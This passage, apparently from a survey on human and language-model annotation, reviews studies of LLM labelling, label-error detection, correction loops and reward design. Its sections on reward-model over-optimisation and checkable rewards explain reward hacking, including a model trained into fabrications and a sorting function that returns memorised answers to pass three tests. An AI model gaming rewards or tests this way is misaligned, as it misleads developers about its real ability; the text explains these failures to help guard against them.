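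An imperfect reward model does not always lead to a decline in quality. Suppose its errors and the true quality of answers are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Then, on average, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement, however hard the system selects for high scores. Quality falls only if the answers with the highest scores are worse than those scoring slightly lower. This is plausible for language models, because the number of possible texts is enormous and people have judged very few of them. Developers still have to test whether it is true of a particular reward model.

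In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they always knew the "true" score, and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. As they optimised harder against the smaller models, the true score first rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking the answer that a smaller model scored highest out of many, the true score closely followed d × (a − b × d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models could be optimised against harder before the true score fell. The experiment doesn't show where the peak lies with human judges, who may have blind spots of their own.

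Developers commonly guard against over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its starting point. In place of the score alone, training maximises:

score − β × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the new model produces each answer with its original probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example above, a β of 1 keeps fabrications down to 0.4% of answers, but average true quality reaches only 0.58 because the penalty also limits the increase in good answers. With a β of 0.1, over 99% of answers are fabrications. The best value lies in between, but the reward model can't identify it because it scores fabrications at 2, so people have to judge fresh outputs as training goes on.

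### What the theorems assume about people

Most of these results represent a person as a set of fixed probabilities. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, assumes that an annotator's error rates stay the same throughout the day and are the same for easy and difficult emails. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that allow some examples to be harder than others, but these have more unknowns and so need more labels. If an annotator's accuracy falls from 95% to 75% over a day, the average is close to 85%, which overstates the accuracy of the late labels. The average overstates it even more if the system saves the hardest examples for last.

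The methods for combining labels also assume that each example has one correct answer. Suppose a few annotators of social media posts speak a dialect and recognise a phrase in it as friendly, while most don't know the dialect and find the phrase insulting. The Dawid–Skene algorithm will treat the dialect speakers' answers as errors and give those annotators less weight, because it can't distinguish an annotator who knows more from one who is mistaken. Collecting more labels from the same group won't correct this, although a few independently checked answers might.

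The theory of preference learning describes what people choose, which may not be what serves them best. If readers favour confident but wrong answers, a reward model trained perfectly on their choices will score those answers higher too. Adding more readers reduces the random error in the scores but does not remove this bias. The theory also assumes that people have a preference before they are asked. But a person comparing two legal arguments may form an opinion only while reading them, and may form a different one if the order is reversed.

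An annotator in these formulas is anything that produces labels with certain error rates, whether a person or a model. A language model would therefore be a better choice than the available workers if it were more accurate and its errors overlapped less. Mathematics alone can't establish how often real annotators are right or make the same mistakes, so finding out whether such a model exists for a given task requires having people and models label the same examples.

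## Experiments comparing people and language models as annotators

Language models became serious competitors to paid annotators in 2023. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared labels for tweets and news articles from trained political science students, crowd workers on Mechanical Turk and ChatGPT. All three used the same codebook of written instructions, and ChatGPT was given no labelled examples. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation (how social media companies decide which posts to remove), what its topic was and which side it took. Measured against the students' labels, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers.

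ChatGPT cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of the price of crowd work, so 100,000 labels would cost roughly $300 from the model and $9,000 from the crowd. A model also works faster than people, doesn't get tired, and can be more consistent. When Gilardi and colleagues ran ChatGPT twice on the same texts, it gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% at a setting that makes its output less random. Two students gave the same label 79% of the time, and two crowd workers 56%.

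The consistency figures make ChatGPT look more reliable than it was, because two runs of the same model share its mistakes, just as one student's answers would if the student were asked twice. ChatGPT's accuracy was well below its consistency. On the four tests of whether a text was relevant to a subject, it was right between 59% and 83% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. The accuracy figures also exclude every text on which the two students disagreed, so many of the hardest cases didn't count. Because the experiment treated the students' labels as correct, it could not have shown that ChatGPT was better than the students.

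Comparison with crowd workers is a fairly weak test of how well language models annotate. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) takes annotation tasks from 14 published papers and compares language models with 165 American crowd workers. Agreement between the models and the original human annotators closely followed agreement among those annotators, on both reliable and unreliable tasks. The crowd workers consistently agreed with the original annotators less than the models did.

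Annotators' training matters as well. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed a feeling, judged someone's behaviour or evaluated a thing. The students often disagreed with one another. The models' labels matched those of an experienced researcher better, and the best result, after fine-tuning, was an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1). A model can therefore look better or worse than human annotators depending on who the annotators are. In this study, the standard was one person's labels for 440 sentences, and none of the students was a native speaker of English.

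### Translation errors in 70 language pairs

Marking the errors in a translation is much harder than deciding what a tweet is about. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with human annotators on this task at Apple, using two annotation schemes. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each error's location, type and severity (major or minor). A formula then adds 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark each error's location and severity, then choose a score from 0 to 100 themselves.

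Apple's own MQM data covered 70 language pairs, and two professional annotators had independently judged each text. The ESA data came from a public competition and covered 14 language pairs in up to five subject areas, making 44 combinations. For each, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with the people significantly more or less than the people agreed with one another:

| Model | MQM: more / no clear difference / less | ESA: more / no clear difference / less |
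|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 / 38 / 7 | 8 / 16 / 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 / 34 / 11 | 3 / 9 / 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 / 42 / 18 | 6 / 15 / 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 / 12 / 55 | 3 / 13 / 28 |

On MQM, Gemini and GPT-OSS matched or exceeded human agreement for most language pairs. But 20 of Gemini's 25 wins came from the 32 pairs that didn't include English, where the people agreed with one another least. Nearly all the human and model agreement scores were below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

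When people agree little with each other, a model can beat such a standard and still be a poor judge of translations. As a simplified example, suppose each person's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of the translations, and all errors are independent. Two people's scores will then have a correlation of only 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A model whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality will reach 0.30 with each person, which beats the human standard. Even a perfect judge would only reach 0.5, so low human agreement also makes it hard to tell how good the best models are.

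The models did worst on minor errors. On a public test of English–German and Chinese–English translation, the minor errors marked by two people overlapped with an F1 of 0.33, while those marked by a model and a person overlapped with an F1 of 0.12 to 0.17. For major errors, the F1 was 0.45 between two people and 0.31 to 0.43 between a model and a person. This weakness will matter more as translation improves, because the best systems will differ mainly in their minor errors.

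The models also had trouble locating errors. In the ESA data, the characters that two people marked overlapped with an F1 of 0.43, while the overlap between a model and a person never exceeded 0.18. At least 80% of the character positions the models gave didn't match the words they quoted as wrong, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words to make a fair comparison.

The models failed most strikingly on translations into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of these were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabic speakers share. Under the instructions, a translation in the wrong variety should score zero. People consistently gave these translations zero, with agreement above 0.90, while the models gave them high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

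The human labels sometimes looked wrong. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was close to zero or negative, and Gemini's labels agreed with one round much more than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues took this as a sign of problems in one round. A model can therefore help a team find bad human labels, although someone still has to read the translations to check whether the model or the human annotator is right. The four models weren't the strongest available in 2026, and the researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in three of them, so these results probably understate what models can do.

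Languages with little training data cause trouble in other tasks too. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) asked 17 models to identify different kinds of hate speech in 5,000 Bangla social media comments. They told each model to act as an annotator with a particular identity, such as a woman or a Muslim, and then changed only the identity or the wording of the instructions. The labels often changed, and larger models weren't reliably more consistent than small ones. Real annotators from different groups also disagree about hate speech, so a label that changes with the identity isn't necessarily a mistake, but it is harder to defend one that changes when the same instructions are reworded. Most of these models date from 2023 to early 2025.

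### A test for replacing annotators

A fixed accuracy target is a poor way to decide whether a model can replace people, because a careful annotator might match the majority label 95% of the time on an easy task and 70% of the time on a hard one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest comparing the model with each annotator in turn. Their test needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 examples:

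1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna.
2. For each example, check how well Anna's label matches the other annotators' labels, and how well the model's label matches them.
3. Calculate the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as Anna, and the share on which she does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract a margin from Anna's share, because her labels cost more, and test whether the model's share is significantly larger than what remains.
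5. Do the same for every other annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose Anna and the model tie on 80 of 100 emails, the model does better on 12 and Anna does better on 8. The model's share is 92% and Anna's is 88%. With a margin of 10 points, the model only has to beat 78%, which it easily does. Now suppose they tie on 75, the model does better on 10 and Anna does better on 15. The model's 85% is still above Anna's reduced share of 80%, but with 100 emails the difference could easily be chance, so the model doesn't win. With 400 emails in the same proportions, it would win before the correction for several tests, even though Anna is slightly better. The margin is meant to allow this, on the view that a small loss of quality can be worth a large saving.

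Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. This is encouraging for anyone willing to search for the right combination, but a typical model may pass less often.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, gives a better idea of the typical result. It removes the requirement that the same annotators label every example, which 11 of its 20 datasets didn't meet. The test draws several human labels for each example, replaces one with the model's label and calculates agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) with and without the replacement. It repeats this many times on random samples. A model passes if the results show with high confidence that the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%. If human agreement is 0.90, disagreement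 is 0.10, so agreement may fall only to 0.89. If human agreement is 0.40, it may fall to 0.34.

The researchers tested 18 models, which passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when each model used whichever of five prompting methods worked best for it. The result depended mostly on the task. About 100 examples were often enough for the test, so a team can run it before paying for thousands of labels. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people share little judgment for a model to preserve.

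Both tests compare a model with what most annotators think. If the annotators share a mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will do well. A model can also pass while consistently contradicting a small group, such as the dialect speakers in the earlier example, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group whose views matter.

### When accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

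Researchers often label texts to compare groups, for instance to find out whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. For this purpose, it matters which texts a model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose two groups of customers each send 1,000 complaints, and 200 in each group are angry. A model labels everything correctly except for 40 calm complaints from one group, which it labels angry because of the way these customers write. Its accuracy is 98%, but 24% of that group's complaints are labeled angry, compared with 20% of the other's. The difference is significant in a standard test (p = 0.03), even though the true share is 20% in both groups.

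In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model or prompt leads to a wrong conclusion, which they call "hacking" whether or not anyone intended it. They took 37 annotation tasks from published social science research, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the conclusion from human labels.

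Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. Random labels did so 53% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better for this purpose. Each percentage is the average of two error rates, one for cases where human labels showed no significant difference and one for cases where they did. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

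High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't eliminate it. In one task, a combination of model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was unrelated to how well people agreed on the task, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions. The test measures how often a model's labels match people's, but not whether its errors are more common in one of the groups that a study compares.

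By choosing among the models and prompts in the experiment, a researcher could also deliberately produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed, and reverse 68% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt before they see the results, and report every version they tried.

With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% or more for uncorrected model labels. Statistical methods that use a human-labelled sample to correct the model's errors also reduced false positives, but missed many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall error rate was about 20%.

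This comparison favours people, because the sampled human labels came from the same set that defined the right answers. The researchers had also removed examples on which annotators disagreed, so the human labels looked cleaner than they would in an ordinary project. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should make fewer errors. But fewer errors aren't enough if they still fall unevenly across the groups a study compares, so the study needs some human labels from each group.

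### Where expert time should go

If a model can label the easy cases, experts can spend their time on the difficult ones. In a project on mathematics tutoring, He and colleagues, whose disagreement score appeared in the discussion of active learning, tested several ways of dividing the work like this. Two education experts had developed a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do, plus "none". They spent six months labelling remarks, discussing disagreements and revising the rules, and each estimated that the project took about 300 hours.

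The researchers had six models use the earliest version of the codebook to label 6,595 remarks that the experts had never seen. They picked out remarks on which the models disagreed and tried three ways of getting help from the experts. In one, the experts edited a model's proposed changes to the codebook. In another, they answered a model's questions about unclear rules. In the third, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained why, without seeing the models' labels. A model then used the experts' answers or explanations to rewrite the codebook.

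To compare the results, the same six models applied each codebook to 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled:

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's changes | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
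| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | about 300 hours for the whole project | 57.8% |

A model working alone could identify where the rules were unclear but could not predict how the experts would decide those cases. Editing the rules it proposed helped little, perhaps because a plausible rule is hard to judge without a case to apply it to. Experts supplied the decisions the model could not predict by labelling disputed remarks and giving their reasons. Most of the improvement came on the labels that had caused the most disagreement, where F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

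The experts took part after finishing the six-month project, and their explanations drew on what they had learned from it, so the result doesn't show that three hours can replace six months. They had also produced the labels used in the test. Their own codebook may have scored lower partly because they wrote it for people, while the model rewrote its version for models. The study covered only one project with two experts, and more than a third of the best labels were still wrong.

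The experiment also doesn't show how much choosing disputed remarks helped, since no group of experts explained randomly chosen remarks for comparison. On 825 remarks from the start of the project, the models' accuracy fell as their disagreement rose. Disputed remarks therefore contained more errors to fix, which is some indirect evidence that choosing them helped.

A second model can also direct people's attention by looking for mistakes. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one model label a whole dataset and another estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People would then check only the labels most likely to be wrong. The researchers used the resulting labels to train smaller models on images, short texts and questions about medical scans. On most datasets, these models came within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, while the method saved up to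 90% of the cost of human annotation. The second model usually found errors best when it came from a different developer than the first, which fits the earlier finding that models' errors overlap.

These savings depend on people making the right corrections and the second model flagging the mistakes. As in active learning, experts should also check a random sample to estimate how many errors the second model misses.

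Together, the experiments support using a model for routine labeling once it has passed a test on that task. Experts are more useful for explaining disputed cases, checking randomly selected ones and labeling the examples used for evaluation. They should label those examples before seeing any model's answers, which may otherwise influence their labels and inflate the model's score.

### Preferences, model feedback and checkable answers

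The reward used to fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning can be based on comparisons made by people, as in InstructGPT, or by a language model. In 2022, Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model uses them to decide which of two answers is less harmful. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 paper from Google researchers, directly compared model feedback with human feedback. For summaries, human judges preferred a model trained on AI feedback to the original model 71% of the time, and a model trained on human feedback to the original 73% of the time. When judges compared the two trained models with each other, they preferred each about half the time.

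Model feedback can replace thousands of individual comparisons on a task that models judge well, but it is riskier where models make the same mistakes. If developers rewarded a translation system with scores from the models in Apple's experiment, the system would score well for writing Modern Standard Arabic to Egyptian readers, and training would reinforce the mistake. In *AltRA-Test*, most combinations of model and dataset failed with the standard prompt, which suggests that such problems are common enough to check for. Catching this one requires someone who knows Egyptian Arabic to judge a few of the answers, though not all of them.

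In mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can supply the reward instead. In its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training an experimental version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of how to reason. The model received rewards for correct answers and for following a set format, and its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek did not use a reward model at this stage because of the risk of reward hacking.

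Checkable rewards were very effective for the part of the task that a program could check, but R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages. The reward didn't discourage this, because a correct answer counted however badly the model explained it. For the final R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language and, for general questions, reward models that reflected human preferences.

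A checkable reward also depends on a person writing a good check. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing a function that sorts numbers, and tests the function on three lists. A function that just returns the right answers for those three lists will get full marks without being able to sort. Adding random lists to the tests fixes this, but someone has to think of doing so, and also of testing negative numbers, empty lists and anything else the tests leave out.

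Many useful tasks are harder to check than a mathematics problem but aren't purely a matter of taste. A doctor can't write a program that recognises good medical advice, but can say that an answer about chest pain must tell the user to seek emergency care. For HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 such criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and a model grader checks answers against them. Developers can also use criteria like these as a training reward. People then supply fewer ratings and more principles, criteria, tests and hard cases. A mistake in any of these does more damage than a mistake in a single label because it affects many more outputs.

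### Annotators who use chatbots

All these comparisons assume that human labels come from people. Annotators can now ask a chatbot for the answer, and those paid per item have a good reason to. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific, a research recruitment website, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

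Both figures are for written answers, where a chatbot saves the most effort. They don't show how many people use a chatbot to choose between "phishing" and "legitimate", which takes a single click. The Prolific figure may also be too low, because some people won't admit to breaking a study's rules.

Even moderate use of language models by annotators could distort a comparison between people and models. Suppose people label emails correctly 80% of the time and a model does so 75% of the time, with two possible labels and independent errors. Two people agree on 68% of emails, and the model agrees with a person on 65%, so the model correctly looks slightly worse. If people secretly copy 34% of their labels from that same model, agreement between two people rises to 70%, but agreement between the model and a person rises to 77%. The model now appears to be the better annotator, although it hasn't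 improved. A team that replaced its annotators because of this result would be relying on the model's agreement with its own copied labels. Copying also harms training data, because annotators who consult the same chatbot share its mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove those.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* disabled copying and pasting for its crowd workers to make copying answers harder, and added several checks for bots and careless answers. The workers' labels still agreed with the human annotators' labels less than the models' labels did. This suggests that many workers weren't simply passing on a good model's answers, and that chatbots aren't the only reason for poor crowd data. But workers could still photograph the screen with a phone, and no check can establish with certainty that a person chose a label unaided.

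An annotator who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term and then chooses the label themselves still contributes a judgment, but one who accepts the chatbot's label without reading the example does not. The two cases look the same in a dataset that records only the final label. For evaluation sets, where independence matters most, the safest approach is to pay a few known experts by time instead of by item, and to ask them for a short reason in important cases. They could use a chatbot to write the reason too, but a team that knows its annotators can discuss it with them.

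## Experiments and case reports on correcting labels, drafts and actions

Corrections to a model's labels, drafts and actions become training data in different ways. If someone changes an email's label from "legitimate" to "phishing", the next model trains on the new label. If someone edits a draft, developers can train the model to produce the edited version, or treat the two versions as a comparison in which the person preferred the edited one. If someone takes the controls from a robot, the recording shows what to do in a situation that the robot's own actions led to. Each kind of correction depends on a person noticing the mistake, and people notice some mistakes far more reliably than others.

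### Labels that a model disputes

Confident learning, a common way to find wrong labels, uses a model to choose which labels people should recheck. A team splits its dataset into, say, five parts, trains a model on four of them and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. It repeats this until every example has a prediction from a model that was not trained on that example. For each category, the method averages the predicted probability of that category over the examples labelled with it. If an email labelled "legitimate" gets a higher phishing probability than the average for emails labelled "phishing", the method flags its label as a probable error.

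These counts give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The method then ranks the examples by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. If the estimate is 300, people recheck the 300 examples with the lowest margins. An email labelled "legitimate" that the model gives a 92% probability of being phishing has a margin of 0.08 − 0.92, or −0.84, which puts it near the bottom.

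Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied this method to ten well-known collections of images, texts and sounds. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and an estimated 3.3% of labels were wrong. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.1% for a set of quick sketches.

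Workers rechecked 5,440 of 50,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and rejected 2,916 labels. Only about half of these had a clear replacement. For the rest, the photograph showed both suggested objects or neither, or the workers disagreed.

The true average must be higher than 3.3%, because nobody checked the labels that the method didn't flag. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had people check every label in RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. It is the standard test of document classification, but its creators never published a codebook. Larson and Leach wrote one, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the labels against it. The project lead reviewed all the labels that the students rejected or doubted,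 and a sample of those they accepted.

About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, and roughly half of the mislabelled pages didn't fit any of the 16 categories. Of the pages labelled "letter", 31% were mislabelled, and most of those that did fit another category were memos. The students sometimes disagreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 1,500 pages.

Larson and Leach then tried confident learning on the 40,000 test pages with eleven different models. Depending on the model, it found only 11–23% of the labels that people had judged wrong or doubtful, and 40–57% of its flags were right. The method assumes that errors are rare, but so many memos in this collection were labelled "letter" that the models learned to classify such memos as letters and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. The most accurate of the eleven models found the fewest errors. Northcutt and colleagues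 had seen a similar pattern in 2021. On mislabelled examples, larger models matched the original labels better than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels worse.

A random sample would have revealed the problem with much less work. In an earlier study, Larson and other researchers had checked 1,000 training pages per category and estimated the error rate at 9.8%, compared with 10.45% in the full check of the training data. But someone still has to find the errors outside the sample. Larson and Leach corrected the labels, removed duplicate pages and repaired several other defects. Together, these changes raised the scores of the 13 models they retrained by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

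Newer methods need less computing to flag suspect labels. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) needs only the finished model and checks 5,000 examples in 14 seconds. Confident learning took about 23 minutes of computing on the same task because it had to train four more models. The new method also separated wrong labels from right ones better in every run where the errors ran mainly in certain directions, such as memos mislabeled as letters. But it relies on a model trained on the disputed labels, so it too might miss a mistake that runs through a whole category.

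A disputed label may also be correct and the example just difficult. Test builders who want hard questions often keep the images that models get wrong, but *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows that this also collects mislabeled images. On one set chosen this way, 36 other models were right only 22% of the time, and about half of their errors were on mislabeled images. A team that trained its next model on such "hard cases" without rechecking them would teach it many of the labeling mistakes.

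### Marking translation errors from a draft

Annotators who mark translation errors spend much of their time searching for them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 first marked suspected errors in English–German translations. Professional translators then deleted false alarms, marked errors it had missed and scored each passage from 0 to 100. They finished with 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.5 for translators who worked without GPT-4's marks.

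This doesn't mean they found three times as many real errors. GPT-4 alone had marked 1.5 errors per passage, and the researchers wanted it to mark too many, because deleting a false alarm is quicker than finding a missed error. The scores are better evidence of quality, because they matched a separate expert annotation of the same translations more closely than the unassisted scores did. The correlation between two translators' scores also rose from 0.38 to 0.53, but people who start from the same draft tend to agree even where it is wrong.

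The translators saved little time, taking 52 seconds per passage instead of 58. Zouhar and colleagues later calculated that skipping the 24% of passages in which GPT-4 had marked no errors could have saved up to 24% of the budget. The translators had added no errors to 88% of these passages, and giving all the skipped passages full marks would have swapped only one pair of the 13 translation systems in the ranking. However, the translators had seen that GPT-4 marked no errors in these passages, which may have made them search less carefully. A fairer test would have had other translators annotate the same passages without a draft.

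In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators draft annotations without telling them the source. Each draft came from the same translator's earlier work, another translator or an automatic system. Starting from an automatic draft took 12% less time than starting from nothing for Chinese–English, but only 2% less for English–German.

The small savings make sense because these automatic systems marked far fewer errors than people do. For every 100 errors marked in an automatic draft, translators deleted or changed about half and marked another 174 in Chinese–English and 202 in English–German. When they reviewed their own earlier annotations, they marked another 30 to 41 errors for every 100 already there, so a second look helps even without an automatic draft. In nearly every comparison, annotations that began with an automatic draft agreed better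 with other people's double-checked annotations than those made from scratch.

The two experiments suggest that drafts improve annotations at about the same cost. They used GPT-4 and an early version of Gemini, and stronger models should save more time. Better drafts contain fewer mistakes, but those that remain are subtler and harder for people to catch.

### Nine rounds with a medieval Latin parser

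In *Correction as Annotation*, a 2026 case report by Gabriel Pizzorno of Harvard's history department, the corrected drafts trained the system that wrote the next ones, unlike in the translation experiments. Pizzorno wanted to analyse 160 inventories of goods from Marseille, written between 1258 and 1446 in Latin mixed with the local Occitan. They contain 6,903 sentences and about 47,000 words. A parser has to label each word's part of speech and link it to the word it depends on, such as "red" to "tunic".

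Existing Latin parsers did badly on these texts. Pizzorno took one that had learned mainly from the works of Thomas Aquinas, let it annotate about 200 randomly chosen sentences, and corrected the result by hand. The corrected sentences trained a new parser, which annotated the next 200. In each round, Pizzorno trained the parser from scratch on all the sentences corrected so far:

| Round | Sentences corrected so far | Minutes per sentence | Links changed in the draft | New parser: parts of speech correct | New parser: links correct |
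|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 80.1% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 204 | 2.57 | 54.3% | 74.3% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 404 | 1.60 | 31.5% | 71.8% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 604 | 1.28 | 23.2% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| 4 | 804 | 0.95 | 22.2% | 81.7% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 1,004 | 0.85 | 14.1% | 82.9% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 1,204 | 0.78 | 17.8% | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| 7 | 1,404 | 0.75 | 15.6% | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| 8 | 1,604 | 0.65 | 17.8% | 97.7% | 92.4% |
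| 9 | 1,804 | 0.50 | 18.0% | 97.7% | 91.7% |

After 33 hours of corrections, the parser got 92% of the links right on a separate test of 200 sentences. It had trained on 1,804 sentences, compared with 26,977 for the Aquinas parser. Part-of-speech accuracy fell at first, mostly because the parser began to mislabel prepositions. Its accuracy on prepositions dropped from 98% to 4% by the second round and didn't fully recover until the sixth.

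The largest jumps came in rounds six and eight. Just before each, Pizzorno had also rebuilt the word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how words are used in the inventories. The corrections therefore may not account for all of either jump.

Corrections improved the parser's handling of recurring grammar much more than its vocabulary. Learning how to analyse "one mortar of stone" helps with every entry of the same form, but learning that *sendar* is a silk fabric helps only with that word. The first parser gave the wrong dictionary form for 69 words in the test, and the last one still got 51 of them wrong. Pizzorno recommends expanding the dictionary instead of correcting more sentences.

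Nobody annotated similar sentences from scratch for comparison, so the project can't show how much labour the drafts saved. Time per sentence fell by four fifths, but Pizzorno was also gaining practice, and the first batch contained more long sentences than later ones. The project also can't show whether active learning would have needed fewer sentences. The rise in accuracy is better supported, because every parser was evaluated on the same test set and the improvement was too large to be chance. But Pizzorno had also made the test set by correcting a parser's output, so any mistakes he missed would count as right answers.

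Pizzorno suggests using the share of links changed to decide when to stop, since it needs no test set. In the table, however, this share does not always fall as the parser improves. The parser from round four got about 30% of the links wrong on the test, but Pizzorno changed only 14% of the links in its draft for round five. The parser from round eight got 8% wrong, and he changed 18% of the links in its next draft. The batches contained different sentences, which may explain some of this. Still, a low share can mean either that the draft is good or that the annotator is missing mistakes.

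### Letting models check most of the drafts

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, finds and outlines every object in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Its training data includes millions of images, too many for one expert to correct. A model proposes phrases for each image, and the current version of SAM 3 outlines the matching objects. One check then tests whether the outlines are accurate and fit the phrase, and another tests whether every matching object has an outline. People correct the images that fail.

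At first, people did the checking as well. Meta then fine-tuned language models on people's decisions to accept or reject outlines. These models took over most of the checks, so people could concentrate on the failures. According to Meta, this roughly doubled the annotation rate. The main collection contains about 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines.

If SAM 3 misses a half-hidden cat and the checking model accepts the image, the next version trains on that image with no outline for the cat. People therefore still need to check a random sample of accepted images.

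Another way to reduce human work is to copy a correction to similar images. Shaeri, Woo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals*, describe a system that stores the image, the model's outlines and the person's corrected version. If a model has learned that blue regions are sky, and a person relabels a blue wall as a building, the system searches other images for similar regions and makes the same change there. Shaeri and colleagues report that this took a third to a quarter of the annotation effort of ordinary retraining, and that accuracy rose by up to 9 points on difficult images.

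But the search compares colours and textures, the same features that caused the model's error. A correction to a blue wall could therefore relabel a patch of real sky as a building. A person should check a sample of the copied changes before the model trains on them.

### Taking over from a robot

A reviewer can spend as long as necessary on a label or a draft, but when a robot is about to drop a cup, someone has to take over at once, usually by remote control. The person's corrections become training data, as in DAgger, but they cover only the moments when the person intervened. Developers also have to treat the seconds before the takeover with care, because they contain the mistake and a model that copied the whole recording would learn it.

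The robotics company Physical Intelligence used takeovers to train π\*0.6, a model it described in November 2025. Robots first learned from demonstrations and then attempted tasks such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso, while operators took over when something went wrong. A second model learned from the outcomes to estimate how close the robot was to success at each moment. The company used these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected, and it marked operators' actions during takeovers as good. The robot's model then trained on all the actions with their marks, so that developers could prompt it to produce good ones.

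On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many attempts per hour as before and failed about half as often. They had also learned from their own successes and failures, so these results don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

HIL-SERL, a 2024 system from the University of California, Berkeley, also combined human corrections with reinforcement learning. After one to two and a half hours of practice, its robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as precise assembly, and their average success rate was about twice that of robots trained by imitation. Both systems need an operator who watches the robot and reacts quickly, so each correction takes much more effort than relabelling an email.

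### Corrections without retraining

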